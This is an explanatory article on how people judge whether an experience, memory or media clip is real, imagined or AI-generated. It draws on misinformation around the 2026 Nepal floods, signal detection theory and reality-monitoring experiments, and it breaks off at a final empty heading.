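# How people tell real experience from imagined or synthetic experience as visible errors disappear

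## What does it mean to tell real from synthetic?

People constantly judge where their memories, beliefs and experiences came from, a skill psychologists call source monitoring. Someone who remembers locking the front door may have done it or only intended to. A noise at night may come from the street or from a dream, and a photograph may come from a camera or from a computer program. Synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, make the judgment harder. For some years viewers could often recognise such media by their mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in no known alphabet. Those mistakes are getting rarer, and it is an open question what people can use to judge once they are gone.

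### One flood, three questions

On 26 August 2026, deadly flash floods struck Nepal near the Tibetan border. Within hours, dramatic clips filled social media, according to The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026). Some showed real disasters from other countries or earlier events, others had been digitally manipulated, and several looked entirely AI-generated. *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, Atkinson's fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, found that AI had generated one widely shared clip of a wave hitting a village street. In the clip, a man in a grey shirt splits into two people for a second, and buildings turn into boulders. Google's software also detected an invisible watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector can find.

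Suppose a woman sees the next such clip on her phone, and it has no visible mistakes. If she asks whether it is real, she could mean three things.

She could be asking whether she is perceiving something or imagining it. This perception question is easy while she is watching the phone in her hand, because she is perceiving the clip whether it was generated or recorded by a security camera. It gets harder later, when she may no longer know whether she saw the water flood the street or pictured it while a friend described it.

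More likely she wants to know whether the depicted event happened. The answer depends on the caption as much as on the picture, because viewers can rarely tell from a flood clip alone which flood it shows. Old footage from another country, for example, shows a real flood but not the one in the caption.

Then there is the file question: what produced the file? The answer may be a camera, a generator or some mixture of the two.

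Whether an event happened is a separate question from whether a file came from a camera. A camera needs something in front of it, so a recording of a flood used to be decent evidence of a flood, but a camera can also record a performance. One video that circulated as footage of women killed in the Nepal flood came from a camera, and the women were alive. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) established that an Instagram creator had posted it on 3 July, more than seven weeks before the flood. A later behind-the-scenes clip from the same account shows some women relaxing while others hold their poses, and one arranging another's hair in the water. The video had already circulated in July as footage of flood victims in Assam, India. The version that spread in August had a still from genuine security-camera footage of the Nepal disaster in one corner. Borkotoky points out in *How To Tell If A Disaster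 Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (2026) that no detection tool would have caught the staged video, since it involved no AI.

A generator can depict something that did happen. In July 2026 the British broadcaster ITV scheduled a documentary about the 2006 plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives. Creamer (2026), in *ITV Exposure doc to use AI for drama recon*, describes how its makers used AI to recreate the plotters, key events and places too dangerous or remote to film. No camera recorded those scenes, and the makers chose a stylised look to distinguish them from archive footage.

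Some people share AI-generated images without disclosing that they are synthetic. On 27 August, people shared a pair of before-and-after pictures of a Nepalese town, both of which Lead Stories found were AI-generated. The flood had hit Trishuli Bazaar, the place named in one caption, but the pictures do not resemble the town's terrain. Confirming that the flood happened is therefore little help in judging whether the details in the pictures are real. In *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images*, Summers describes a Facebook page that passes off AI images as photographs from the scene of breaking news.

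We can sometimes establish that a clip doesn't show the claimed event even when it is disputed whether the footage is real. A clip of an elephant pulling a man out of floodwater spread as a scene from Nepal. Atkinson traced it to posts of 9 August that placed it in Assam, and treated it as a real incident in India. Borkotoky reports that the footage has physically impossible qualities and that a detection tool identified it as AI-generated. They disagree about whether the footage is real but agree that it does not show the Nepal flood, and the date of the posts is enough to establish this.

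It therefore helps to separate evidence about the file from evidence about the event. On 1 December 2026 Lead Stories examined a video of floodwater in downtown San Francisco. The original TikTok post carried an AI label, and a detector put the probability of AI generation at 99.6%. Both findings concern the file, and they would have been the same if San Francisco had flooded that week. Lead Stories also looked for evidence of the event by searching for news reports of flooding near the Transamerica Pyramid, and found none.

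### Artifacts, cues and provenance

The San Francisco video also contained a business sign and a street sign too blurred to read. Lead Stories took these for artifacts, which are errors that the generating process leaves behind. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed participants examples such as badly rendered hair and a face with three incisors instead of four.

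A cue is any feature a person uses to judge origin, whether or not it is reliable, so the term is broader than "artifact". An artifact becomes a cue once somebody looks for it. Shaky framing, a familiar logo, a plausible caption or a vague sense that the scene looks staged can also be cues. A phone camera in heavy rain will also produce images with unreadable signs, so a blurred sign is informative only to the extent that generators and cameras differ in how often they produce one.

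Provenance is the record of what made a file, when it was made, and how people changed it afterwards. It doesn't have to be visible in the picture. The 3 July upload date that exposed the staged video is a small piece of provenance, and cryptographically signed records are an attempt to provide a fuller history.

### Two viewers with the same score

Researchers usually study the file question by showing people a mixture of items and asking them to sort the real from the synthetic. In these tests, an item is "real" if a camera or microphone recorded it. The staged video of the drowned women would therefore count as real, and someone with a perfect score could still be deceived by it.

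Scoring the test by percentage correct mixes how well a person can tell the items apart with which answer the person prefers to give. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard tutorial, includes an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of a radiological society noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. Part of the explanation was that some radiologists were readier than others to answer "diseased".

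In this theory, every item gives the viewer some impression of how synthetic it looks. These impressions vary, because some photographs look odd and some generated pictures look fine. The impressions from real items form a bell curve. Those from synthetic items form a second curve, shifted towards "looks synthetic" if the viewer can detect any difference, and the two curves usually overlap. The viewer settles on a cutoff, called the criterion, and answers "synthetic" to every item above it.

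Two proportions then describe the viewer's performance. With "synthetic" as the signal to detect, the hit rate H is the share of synthetic items that the viewer calls synthetic. The false-alarm rate F is the share of real items that the viewer calls synthetic. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) follow from them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve centered at 0, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). That proportion of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position. Half the area lies to the left of the center, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the center, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. This conversion is useful because percentage points are not equally hard to gain. Going from 50% to 60% takes a shift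 of about 0.25 standard deviations, while going from 89% to 99% takes about 1.1.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centers of two distributions, one of the viewer's impressions of real items and one of their impressions of synthetic items. At a d′ of 0 the viewer cannot tell the items apart, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* treats 3 as close to perfect. For a viewer with no bias toward either answer, and equal numbers of real and synthetic items, a d′ of 1 means about 69% correct, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%. A negative d′ means that the viewer answers "synthetic" more often for real items than for synthetic ones.

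Response bias, c, is the distance between the viewer's criterion and the neutral point halfway between the heaps. If c is positive, an item must look very synthetic before the viewer will call it synthetic, so the viewer leans towards "real". If c is negative, the viewer leans towards "synthetic".

An example from Stanislaw and Todorov can be used to check the formulas. The heaps lie two standard deviations apart, and the criterion sits half a standard deviation above the middle of the lower heap. About 31% of the lower heap and 93% of the upper heap lie above the criterion, so F = 0.31 and H = 0.93. The z values are −0.5 and 1.5, which give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. This value of c matches the criterion's position, because the neutral point is one standard deviation above the middle of the lower heap and the criterion is half a standard deviation below that point.

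The share of clips a viewer judges correctly, when half are real and half are synthetic, is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, according to teaching notes from the University of Birmingham.

| | Trusting viewer | Suspicious viewer |
|---|---|---|
| H (synthetic clips called synthetic) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F (real clips called synthetic) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share correct | 60% | 60% |
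| z(H) | −0.25 | +0.84 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | +0.25 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c | +0.55 | −0.55 |

The two viewers have the same accuracy and sensitivity but make opposite errors. Out of 100 synthetic and 100 real clips, the trusting viewer accepts 60 synthetic clips and rejects 20 real ones, while the suspicious viewer accepts 20 synthetic clips and rejects 60 real ones. After the Nepal flood, when families were searching for missing relatives, rejecting most of the genuine footage would also have been a serious failure. Accuracy alone doesn't show the difference between the two viewers. A warning to be more careful might turn the trusting viewer into the suspicious one, changing her c but not her d′, and her accuracy would not show the change.

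Neither leaning is a mistake in itself. Stanislaw and Todorov note that criminal cases with severe penalties require more evidence for a conviction than civil cases do. Similarly, a newsroom might reasonably set a different cutoff from someone scrolling a feed.

Studies differ in which answer they treat as the signal, and this choice changes the sign of c. Gray and colleagues use "synthetic", so the c values of 0.32 to 0.38 in their untrained groups mean a leaning towards "real". Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, use "real", as does *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. The c of −0.24 that Ivory and colleagues report for faces therefore also means a leaning towards "real", and it would be +0.24 if "synthetic" were the signal. d′ is the same under either choice.

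d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the real and synthetic distributions are both bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. It could easily fail for synthetic media, because a test set that mixes flawless images with botched ones would widen the synthetic distribution.

### From a verdict to a probability

The two viewers' shared accuracy of 60% also depends on the base rate, which is the share of items in a setting that are synthetic. It holds when half of the clips are synthetic. In a feed where one in ten is synthetic, the trusting viewer would be right 76% of the time and the suspicious viewer 44%, with no change in their eyesight or judgment.

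Bayes' rule combines a base rate with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is synthetic than if it is real. In the feed where one clip in ten is synthetic, the odds before looking are 1 to 9. The trusting viewer calls 40% of synthetic clips and 20% of real ones synthetic, so her verdict of "synthetic" has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The suspicious viewer gives that verdict for 80% of synthetic clips and 60% of real ones, a ratio of about 1.33. This raises the probability to only about 13%, so the clip is still probably real whichever viewer calls it synthetic.

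The same arithmetic applies to a single cue. A garbled street sign is strong evidence that a clip is synthetic as long as generators produce such signs often and cameras rarely record them. Once generators can produce text as legible as the text in real footage, a legible sign is about equally common in both kinds of clip. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so seeing one leaves the odds roughly where they were based on the base rate alone.

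## How do people tell a memory of something perceived from a memory of something imagined?

When the woman with the phone later wonders whether she really saw the flooded street, she is doing reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought. People are usually good at it, though most have at some point wondered whether they saw the keys on the table or only imagined seeing them.

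In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people infer the source of a memory from its contents when they recall it, and that memories usually carry no label such as "seen" or "imagined". Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, give the example of an enjoyable film. A memory of seeing the film will probably include more about where and when it happened, and more vivid scenes, than a memory of thinking about going. A memory of a fantasy will usually include more of what Johnson and Raye called cognitive operations, meaning traces of the mental work that produced it.

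These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking experiences, so the two kinds of memory overlap, like the distributions in signal detection theory, and some errors are unavoidable. The model predicts that people will more easily mistake an imagined event for a real one if it is rich in sensory detail, or if it came to mind so easily that it left little trace of effort.

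### Imagining in someone else's voice

Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, tested the first prediction on 24 students. Each student heard an assistant say 15 words and imagined 15 others. One group imagined the words in their own voices, another in a second assistant's voice, and the third in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. About three minutes later, the students took a surprise test that mixed the 30 words with 30 new ones. For each word, they had to say whether they had heard it, had imagined it or it was new.

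| Voice the students imagined | Imagined words called "heard" | Heard words called "imagined" | Recognised words given the right source | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 12% | 7% | 89% | 2.5 |
| A second assistant's | 17% | 12% | 78% | 1.6 |
| The speaker's | 44% | 12% | 62% | 0.8 |

The d′ values come from applying the usual formula to the group averages, with "heard" as the signal and counting only words the students recognised as old. Students who imagined in the speaker's voice attributed more than half of the imagined words they recognised to the speaker. In every group, students rarely made the opposite error of judging a heard word to be imagined. One would expect this pattern if the distribution of imagined words had moved towards that of heard words while the students' cutoff stayed roughly the same.

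The group that imagined the second assistant's voice controls for sensory detail. People may imagine their own voice rather abstractly, in which case imagining any other voice would add detail and cause more confusion. But the second and third groups both imagined someone else's voice, so the amount of detail should have been about the same. The rise from 17% to 44% therefore seems to come from the resemblance to one particular voice.

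The groups had only seven to nine people each, but the main result held in a second experiment, in which 15 women listened to a tape. They attributed to the speaker 35% of the words they had imagined in the speaker's voice and 18% of the words they had imagined in their own. Johnson and colleagues take this as evidence that memory doesn't store a simple "imagined" label. If it did, people should be able to identify imagined words equally easily whichever voice they had imagined.

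The effect also occurs with tastes. Kahan, Mohsen and colleagues (1999), in *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded people and had them taste four common fruits and imagine tasting four others. Some concentrated on a few of each fruit's sensory qualities and some on many. A week later, those who had concentrated on a few could generally tell which fruits they had tasted, while those who had concentrated on many tended to remember tasting the fruits they had only imagined.

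### Traces of effort

Finke and colleagues tested the second prediction with halves of unfamiliar symmetrical shapes. People find it easier to complete a shape in their imagination when its left and right sides mirror each other than when its top and bottom do. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), 24 students rated the two tasks 1.86 and 2.50 on average. Another 96 students then saw some shapes whole and some as halves. Of these students, 48 imagined the missing parts, while the other 48 rated the halves as shown. Later, all 96 had to remember which shapes they had seen whole.

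Students who imagined the missing part did worse at this than students who imagined nothing when the shape was easy to complete, but equally well when it was hard. The researchers attribute this difference to the effort of completing a hard shape, which they think helped students remember that half of it had been missing. They concede that the easy shapes may also have produced better mental pictures, in which case sensory detail would account for some of the difference.

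Dreams fit the same idea because they occur without deliberate effort. Finke and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people had more trouble identifying the source of their real dreams than of dreams they had made up.

Traces of effort help people identify a memory's source only when they could have been the source themselves. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, studied conversations in which students took turns producing words. Telling an internal source from an external one was easier than telling two external sources apart. A camera and an image generator are both external to the viewer, so this difference will matter for synthetic media.

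### Memories of one's own life

To study personal memories, researchers usually ask people to rate qualities such as visual detail, sound and setting. In *Should I believe this?*, Sporer and Sharman (2006) had 240 participants write about an event they had either experienced or invented, and then rate the account. Accounts of real events contained more of these details than invented ones, but accounts of recent events also contained more than accounts of events from before the age of 15. As a real memory ages, it loses some of the detail that distinguishes it from an invented one, so a person who treats a lack of detail as a sign of invention will start to doubt things that happened.

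The participants also rated their own accounts as more detailed than other participants' accounts. Sporer and Sharman infer that people rating their own accounts used more than the written text. Presumably they could also consult the memory itself, which other raters could not.

### Quick impressions and slower checks

In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay published a broader theory, the source monitoring framework, which covers how people tell apart any two sources of a memory. These could be a tabloid and a news magazine, or a story someone read and one they dreamed. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes two ways of deciding. In the more common one, people judge quickly and without deliberation from the qualities that come to mind, so a memory with plenty of visual detail feels like something seen.

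People sometimes reason more slowly about whether a memory is real. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party feels real until one recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to check a memory this way when a mistake would have serious consequences. They can also use evidence from outside memory, such as a train ticket or the word of someone else who was there.

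Both routes can go wrong. The quick one can fail when a memory picks up qualities that belong to a different memory. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen or was related to it in meaning. The more such objects they had seen, the more errors they made. Henkel (2000), in *Cross-modal source monitoring confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found that hearing related sounds could also lead people to claim they had seen what they had imagined.

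The slower process relies on plausibility. Someone who can't remember where they read a political claim may decide it came from a left-wing newspaper because it sounds like one. *Source memory for advertisements* notes that such inferences work well when the world matches people's expectations but mislead them when it doesn't. In a 1981 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people who had waited briefly in an office later remembered books that had not been there and failed to remember a skull that had been. Checking a memory against other memories can also mislead, because those memories have no labels either. If one of them puts Frank's trip in the wrong week, a person who reasons carefully will reject a true memory.

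### Seen or heard, spoken or thought

Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, varied several of these factors in one experiment. The 45 participants read familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy", on a screen in some blocks and heard them through headphones in others. Sometimes they got the whole pair, and sometimes they got only "Laurel and" and had to supply the second word themselves. They then said the completed pair either aloud or silently. In the test, they got the first word and had to say whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or not encountered the pair earlier in the experiment.

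The participants were worse at identifying words they had supplied themselves when they heard the material through headphones than when they read it on the screen. The format made no significant difference for words they had perceived. This fits the model, because a word said silently in one's head resembles a spoken word more than a printed one.

Participants made better source judgments after speaking aloud than after thinking. This is harder to explain, because they also spoke the perceived pairs aloud, so they could not use the sound of their own voice to identify the words they had supplied. Garrison and colleagues suggest that people plan more when they say a word they have just come up with than when they repeat one they were given. They had treated the effect of speaking as an open question before the experiment, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

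Participants were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. This held for both kinds of presentation and for both speaking and thinking. One possible reason is that people accept fairly little sensory detail as proof that they perceived something. Another is that they expect to remember producing something themselves, so when they remember no effort, they conclude that it came from elsewhere. People also mistake perceived things for imagined ones. Jon Simons, one of the experiment's authors, suggested in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017) that this error may lie behind unconscious plagiarism, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for an original one.

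### Qualities or strength?

A rival explanation for some of these results is that people may often ignore a memory's particular qualities and go by its overall strength. Someone who knows that they remember their own ideas well might reason that if they remember a word only faintly, they must have heard it rather than thought it up.

The best evidence for the strength account comes from mistakes about new items, which have no source to remember. People remember words they imagined better than words they perceived, and when they mistake a new word for an old one, they tend to say they perceived it. With pictures, they remember what they saw better, and they tend to say they imagined a new picture that they mistake for an old one. In both cases, they attribute the new item's faint familiarity to whichever kind of memory is usually weaker. Changing the relative strength of the two kinds of memory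 also changes which answer people favour, as the account predicts.

Johnson and Raye's account can also explain the reversal. A new word comes with no trace of effort, so it seems perceived, and a new picture comes with little visual detail, so it seems imagined. But this explanation requires people to give weight to a different quality in each task, while the strength account needs only one rule.

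An experiment can separate the accounts only if it changes the qualities of memories while keeping their strength the same. Garrison and colleagues' headphone result could reflect differences in strength. They argue that weak memories can't explain it, because participants recognised the imagined words in those blocks at least as well as the perceived ones. But recognition was only about 3 percentage points better for imagined words than for perceived words in the headphone blocks, compared with 9 to 13 points in the screen blocks. The two kinds of memory were therefore closer in strength in the headphone blocks, so a person judging by strength alone would also have found those blocks harder.

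The voice experiments are a better test. In the second one, the women failed to recognise about a quarter of the old words, whether they had heard them, imagined them in their own voice or imagined them in the speaker's. Judged by recognition, the memories were about equally strong. But the women mistook imagined words for heard ones nearly twice as often when they had imagined them in the speaker's voice than in their own, which is hard to explain by memory strength.

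Evidence from timing supports the same conclusion. In *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, Johnson, Kounios and Reeder (1994) used a signal to control when people answered questions about pictures they had seen or imagined. People could tell old items from new ones before they could tell seen items from imagined ones. If people based both judgments on the memory's overall strength, there would be no obvious reason for one to lag behind the other.

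The reverse test, changing a memory's strength without changing its qualities, is harder to run. Repeating a thought makes people less likely to attribute it to an outside source, but each repetition adds mental effort as well as strength, so either account can explain the result.

People probably use both the strength of a memory and its qualities, and rely on strength when the qualities tell them little. Strength also seems to affect how sure they feel. In *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, Sanders, Cowell and colleagues start from a 2016 finding by Starns and Ksander that making people remember an item better can increase the number of high-confidence errors they make about its source. A person can be rightly sure that they have met something before and, as a result, feel too sure of a wrong belief about where they met it.

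### Judging someone else's memory

People use much the same criteria to judge what others tell them. In experiments by Johnson, Bush and Mitchell (1998), people more often judged that a description came from a real experience when it contained more perceptual and emotional information. Bastin and Geurten (2026) review this and related research in *Interpersonal memory monitoring judgments and social attitude towards narrators*.

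A listener has only the narrator's description, and the narrator can add detail to it at will. For an experiment on how such detail affects listeners, Bastin and Geurten wrote eight pairs of fictional first-person stories. The two versions in each pair described the same event at about the same length, but one gave precise details of time, place and appearance where the other was vague. The 158 raters judged the narrators of the detailed versions to have more accurate and more faithful memories. Raters who thought better of a narrator's memory also trusted the narrator more.

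People describe real and false memories slightly differently. In *Qualities of the Unreal*, Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986) showed students slides of a traffic accident. Some students saw a slide that included a yield sign. The others saw no sign, but a later question mentioned one in passing, and 21 of those 85 students then said they had seen it.

| Feature of the description | Students who saw the sign | Students who only read about it |
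|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail of the sign | 41% | 19% |
| The student's own thoughts | 3% | 29% |
| Hedges such as "I think" | 12% | 38% |
| Average length | 18 words | 25 words |

By these figures, a mention of the student's own thoughts is about ten times as likely in a false memory as in a real one, although this ratio is based on only about six of 21 false descriptions and two of 68 real ones. Relying on such mentions would also miss most false memories, because about seven in ten of the false descriptions contained none.

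Sixteen other students then tried to sort the descriptions. They got 60% of the real ones and 59% of the false ones right, a d′ of about 0.5. They often gave sensible reasons, such as sensory detail and confidence, but they made poor use of the most informative cue, the writer's thoughts. They cited it for 34% of their "suggested" verdicts and also for 22% of their "real" ones.

Telling judges about the differences helped a little. In a further experiment, hints raised the share of false descriptions that judges caught from 50% to 60%, and judges still identified 63% of the real ones correctly, so the hints had made them better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. With a new set of descriptions, which were of a stop sign, judges without hints did no better than guessing, while those with hints correctly identified 52% of the false descriptions and 57% of the real ones.

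A questioner can also supply the missing detail. When the misleading question about the stop sign mentioned that it was red, 58% of the students who falsely remembered the sign described its colour, compared with 38% when the question left colour out. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but this kind of effect worries courts. *How to tell if a particular memory is true or false* opens with a hypothetical witness who gives a detailed, emotional account of childhood abuse that she recovered in therapy. Such detail is expected of a real memory, but suggestion might also have produced it. Without corroboration, a jury would have little besides her account to judge by.

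### The brain regions involved

Researchers have long suspected that the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, helps people judge where their memories came from. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality-monitoring*, pooled nine brain-scanning studies with 172 healthy people in total. The area was more active when people remembered things they had generated themselves, but only at a lenient statistical threshold. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only remaining result was reduced activity in the fibres running from the front of the right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Lavallé and colleagues had excluded studies that examined only regions chosen in advance, which had provided much of the earlier evidence for the prefrontal area. They still consider the area important, partly because stimulating it has improved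 people's reality monitoring.

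## How do people tell seeing from imagining at the moment it happens?

People also have to distinguish perception from imagination during an experience, which researchers call perceptual reality monitoring. This rarely takes effort, and someone who pictures a flooded street does not step back from the water. Yet seeing and imagining share much of the brain's visual system, so people need some way to tell them apart. The simplest proposal is that imagined things are fainter than seen ones and people use this difference to tell which is which. Recent experiments support this proposal but suggest that faintness is only part of the answer.

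### Perky's hidden projector

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a particular place on a wall. She secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto that place with a magic lantern, an early slide projector. All the participants took the pictures for their own imagery, and one remark from the experiment was "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* quotes Perky's conclusion that an imagined picture "must have much in common with the perception of everyday life".

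Psychologists now use "Perky effect" to mean either mistaking something real for imagination, as Perky's participants did, or the more general loss of sensitivity to real things that can come with imagining.

Perky's method worked only if participants did not suspect a projector. Modern laboratories usually test each person many times, because chance can sway a single answer about a faint picture. But after the first surprise, participants know that a real picture may appear. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, argue that people then turn their attention outwards and become more willing to judge what they experience as real. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris says in Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) that people who know what a study is testing tend to change their answers to what they think is correct. Over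 the decades, the reported Perky effect shrank and eventually reversed.

### Three models and a faint grating

Dijkstra and Fleming avoided the problem by surprising each person only once and recruiting many people online. Participants looked at flickering noise, like the static on an old television, and imagined a grating, a patch of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. After each of ten attempts, they rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth, a real grating slowly appeared in the noise until it was barely visible. For some people it had the same tilt as the grating they were imagining, and for others it was at right angles to it. The experimenters waited until participants had rated their imagery before asking whether there had been a grating on the screen.

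The experiment was designed to choose between three models. In the separate-sources model, people have independent access to what they see and what they imagine, so imagining a grating makes no difference to whether they judge one to be real. In the explaining-away model, which follows Perky, people who intend to imagine something put matching input down to their imagination. In the mixing model, imagery and input add up to one experience, and people judge it real if it is strong enough:

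P = V + αX, and the person answers "real" if P > T

Here V is the strength of the imagery, X is the strength of the signal from the screen, α is the weight given to that signal, and P is the combined strength. T is the reality threshold, the strength a signal must reach before a person judges that it comes from the outside world. P is calculated separately for each tilt, so imagery adds to a grating's signal only if the imagined and real gratings have the same tilt.

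In their simulations, Dijkstra and Fleming set T at 2.5 and gave a faint grating an average strength of 1. Suppose that on one trial a person's imagery has a strength of 2, the grating has a strength of 1, and α is 1.

| Model | Strength of the grating if the person imagines the same one | If the person imagines a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources (P = X) | 1: "imagined" | 1: "imagined" |
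| Explaining away (P = αX − V) | 1 − 2 = −1: "imagined" | 1: "imagined" |
| Mixing (P = V + αX) | 2 + 1 = 3: "real" | 1: "imagined" |

The imagery and the grating together reach the threshold, though neither would alone. The models also make different predictions about vividness. If people attribute matching input to their imagination, those who answer "imagined" should have had the more vivid imagery. If people mix imagery with input, the more vivid imagery should come from those who answer "real", because the imagery and the grating each make the other seem stronger.

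Of the people who imagined the same grating as the one shown, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% of those who imagined a different one. In the matching group, people who answered "real" rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, and those who answered "imagined" rated it at 2.16. Both results support the idea that imagery and perception mix. The researchers analysed 272 of the original 400 people, and excluded most of the others for performing poorly on a separate test of whether they could see the gratings. They also excluded 36 people who reported the wrong grating. For people shown a different grating from the one they imagined, the wrong grating was the imagined one, so some of these 36 may have mistaken pure imagery for a real pattern.

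Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and no grating on the screen, so that nobody could mistakenly rate the vividness of a real grating instead of their imagery. About 40 people, or 12%, still reported a grating. They had rated their imagery as more vivid, at 2.80 on average, against 2.29 for those who correctly answered that they had only imagined it.

The model predicts the direction of these effects much better than their size. In the simulations, the threshold T equals the average strength of imagery, so imagery alone would cross it about half the time. In the experiment, imagery alone crossed it far less often.

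A fixed threshold also fails to explain some results from people with generally vivid imagery. When no grating was shown, they were more likely to report one, as a fixed threshold predicts. But when a grating matching the imagined one was shown, the people who mistook it for imagination had also reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials. With a fixed threshold, they should have been the most likely to call it real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagers find it harder to set a threshold that separates imagery from reality, which implies that thresholds differ between people.

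The threshold may also change with the situation, which would help explain why Perky's participants made the opposite mistake. In 1910 few people had any reason to expect a moving or projected picture on a wall, so they might have needed a very strong signal before judging one to be real. Dijkstra and Fleming also consider that Perky's result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that her participants experienced the pictures as real but concluded that they must be imagining them because they had no other explanation.

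Dijkstra and Fleming doubt that imagining a grating just directs attention to it. People with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, do as well as others on a task that requires attention to a particular visual feature. Attention also wouldn't explain why a real grating made people's imagery more vivid.

### Does imagery help or hinder seeing?

Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, disputes the conclusion that imagery adds to perception. In experiments from the 1960s onwards, the psychologist Sydney Segal and colleagues showed people a faint stimulus on half the trials and asked whether it was there. In one of these experiments, imagining visual objects made people worse at detecting the stimulus, with d′ falling from 2.74 without imagery to 1.70 with it.

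Reeves thinks that imagery strengthens the signal but adds noise in proportion to it. He writes this as

d′ = αS / √(1 + (βS)²)

where S is the d′ that a person achieves without imagery, α is the boost to the signal and β controls the extra noise. For an experiment in which 54 students had to locate a briefly flashed line, the best-fitting values were α = 4 and β = 5. By this formula, imagery raises a d′ of 0.2 to about 0.57 but lowers a d′ of 1.5 to about 0.79. The changeover comes at about 0.77, close to the value of 0.74 that Reeves estimated directly from the data.

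This could explain why the Perky effect declined even if people's thresholds didn't change. Segal used stimuli that people could detect about 90% of the time, whereas many later researchers aimed for about 71% or less. At those lower rates, imagery interferes less with detection and may even help it.

The changeover may be partly a statistical effect, however, because Reeves sorted the results by how well people did without imagery. Some of the lowest scorers were probably unlucky and would have improved on any second measurement, whether or not they were imagining anything. Similarly, some of the highest scorers would have got worse.

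Experiments that vary the stimulus avoid this problem, and Reeves reanalyses one that Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming published in 2022. When a grating was shown at medium contrast, people reported it 55.5% of the time without imagery and 62.2% of the time while imagining the same grating. When no grating was shown, they reported one 4.2% of the time without imagery and 8.0% with it. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore 1.87 without imagery and 1.72 with it. At the lowest contrast Reeves analysed, imagining the same grating raised d′ by only 0.06.

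Reeves takes the fall in d′ at higher contrasts as evidence of suppression, but suppression doesn't explain why people saw more gratings that weren't there. If people simply added imagery to whatever was on the screen, they would say "yes" more often with and without a real grating, as they did. Addition alone would leave d′ unchanged, so the small fall suggests that imagery also adds some noise.

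### Sure of the wrong answer

In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked whether people notice when imagery misleads them. In two experiments, 102 and 111 participants looked for a grating in noise while imagining the same grating, a different one or nothing. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain".

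Here the signal is a real grating, so a positive c means participants leaned towards answering "nothing there". Imagining the same grating lowered c from 0.22 to 0.01 in one experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the other, with no significant change in d′. The mixing model predicts this, because imagery would move the distributions for "grating" and "no grating" by the same amount. But the results would look the same if participants had only become more willing to say "yes".

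Confidence offers a way to tell these apart. A person who knows that imagery makes them too ready to say "yes" should be less sure of their "yes" answers and more sure of their "no" answers. The researchers found no sign of this. In a model fitted to the ratings, the cutoffs between low and high confidence moved along with the cutoff between "no" and "yes". People also said "yes" faster when they imagined the same grating. They were slightly more confident in those answers in the second experiment, but the first showed no clear difference, and the researchers call these simpler comparisons inconclusive. They conclude that imagery changes the experience itself, and that people judge their confidence from the changed experience.

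Many participants knew about the effect when asked afterwards. Their average answer was 68 on a scale where 50 meant that imagining the same grating had made no difference and 100 meant that it had made them much more likely to report one. But participants who gave higher answers were not noticeably more affected, and their answers did not predict their confidence during the task. People can apparently know that imagining something makes them more likely to see it and still not notice when it happens.

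### A signal in the visual brain

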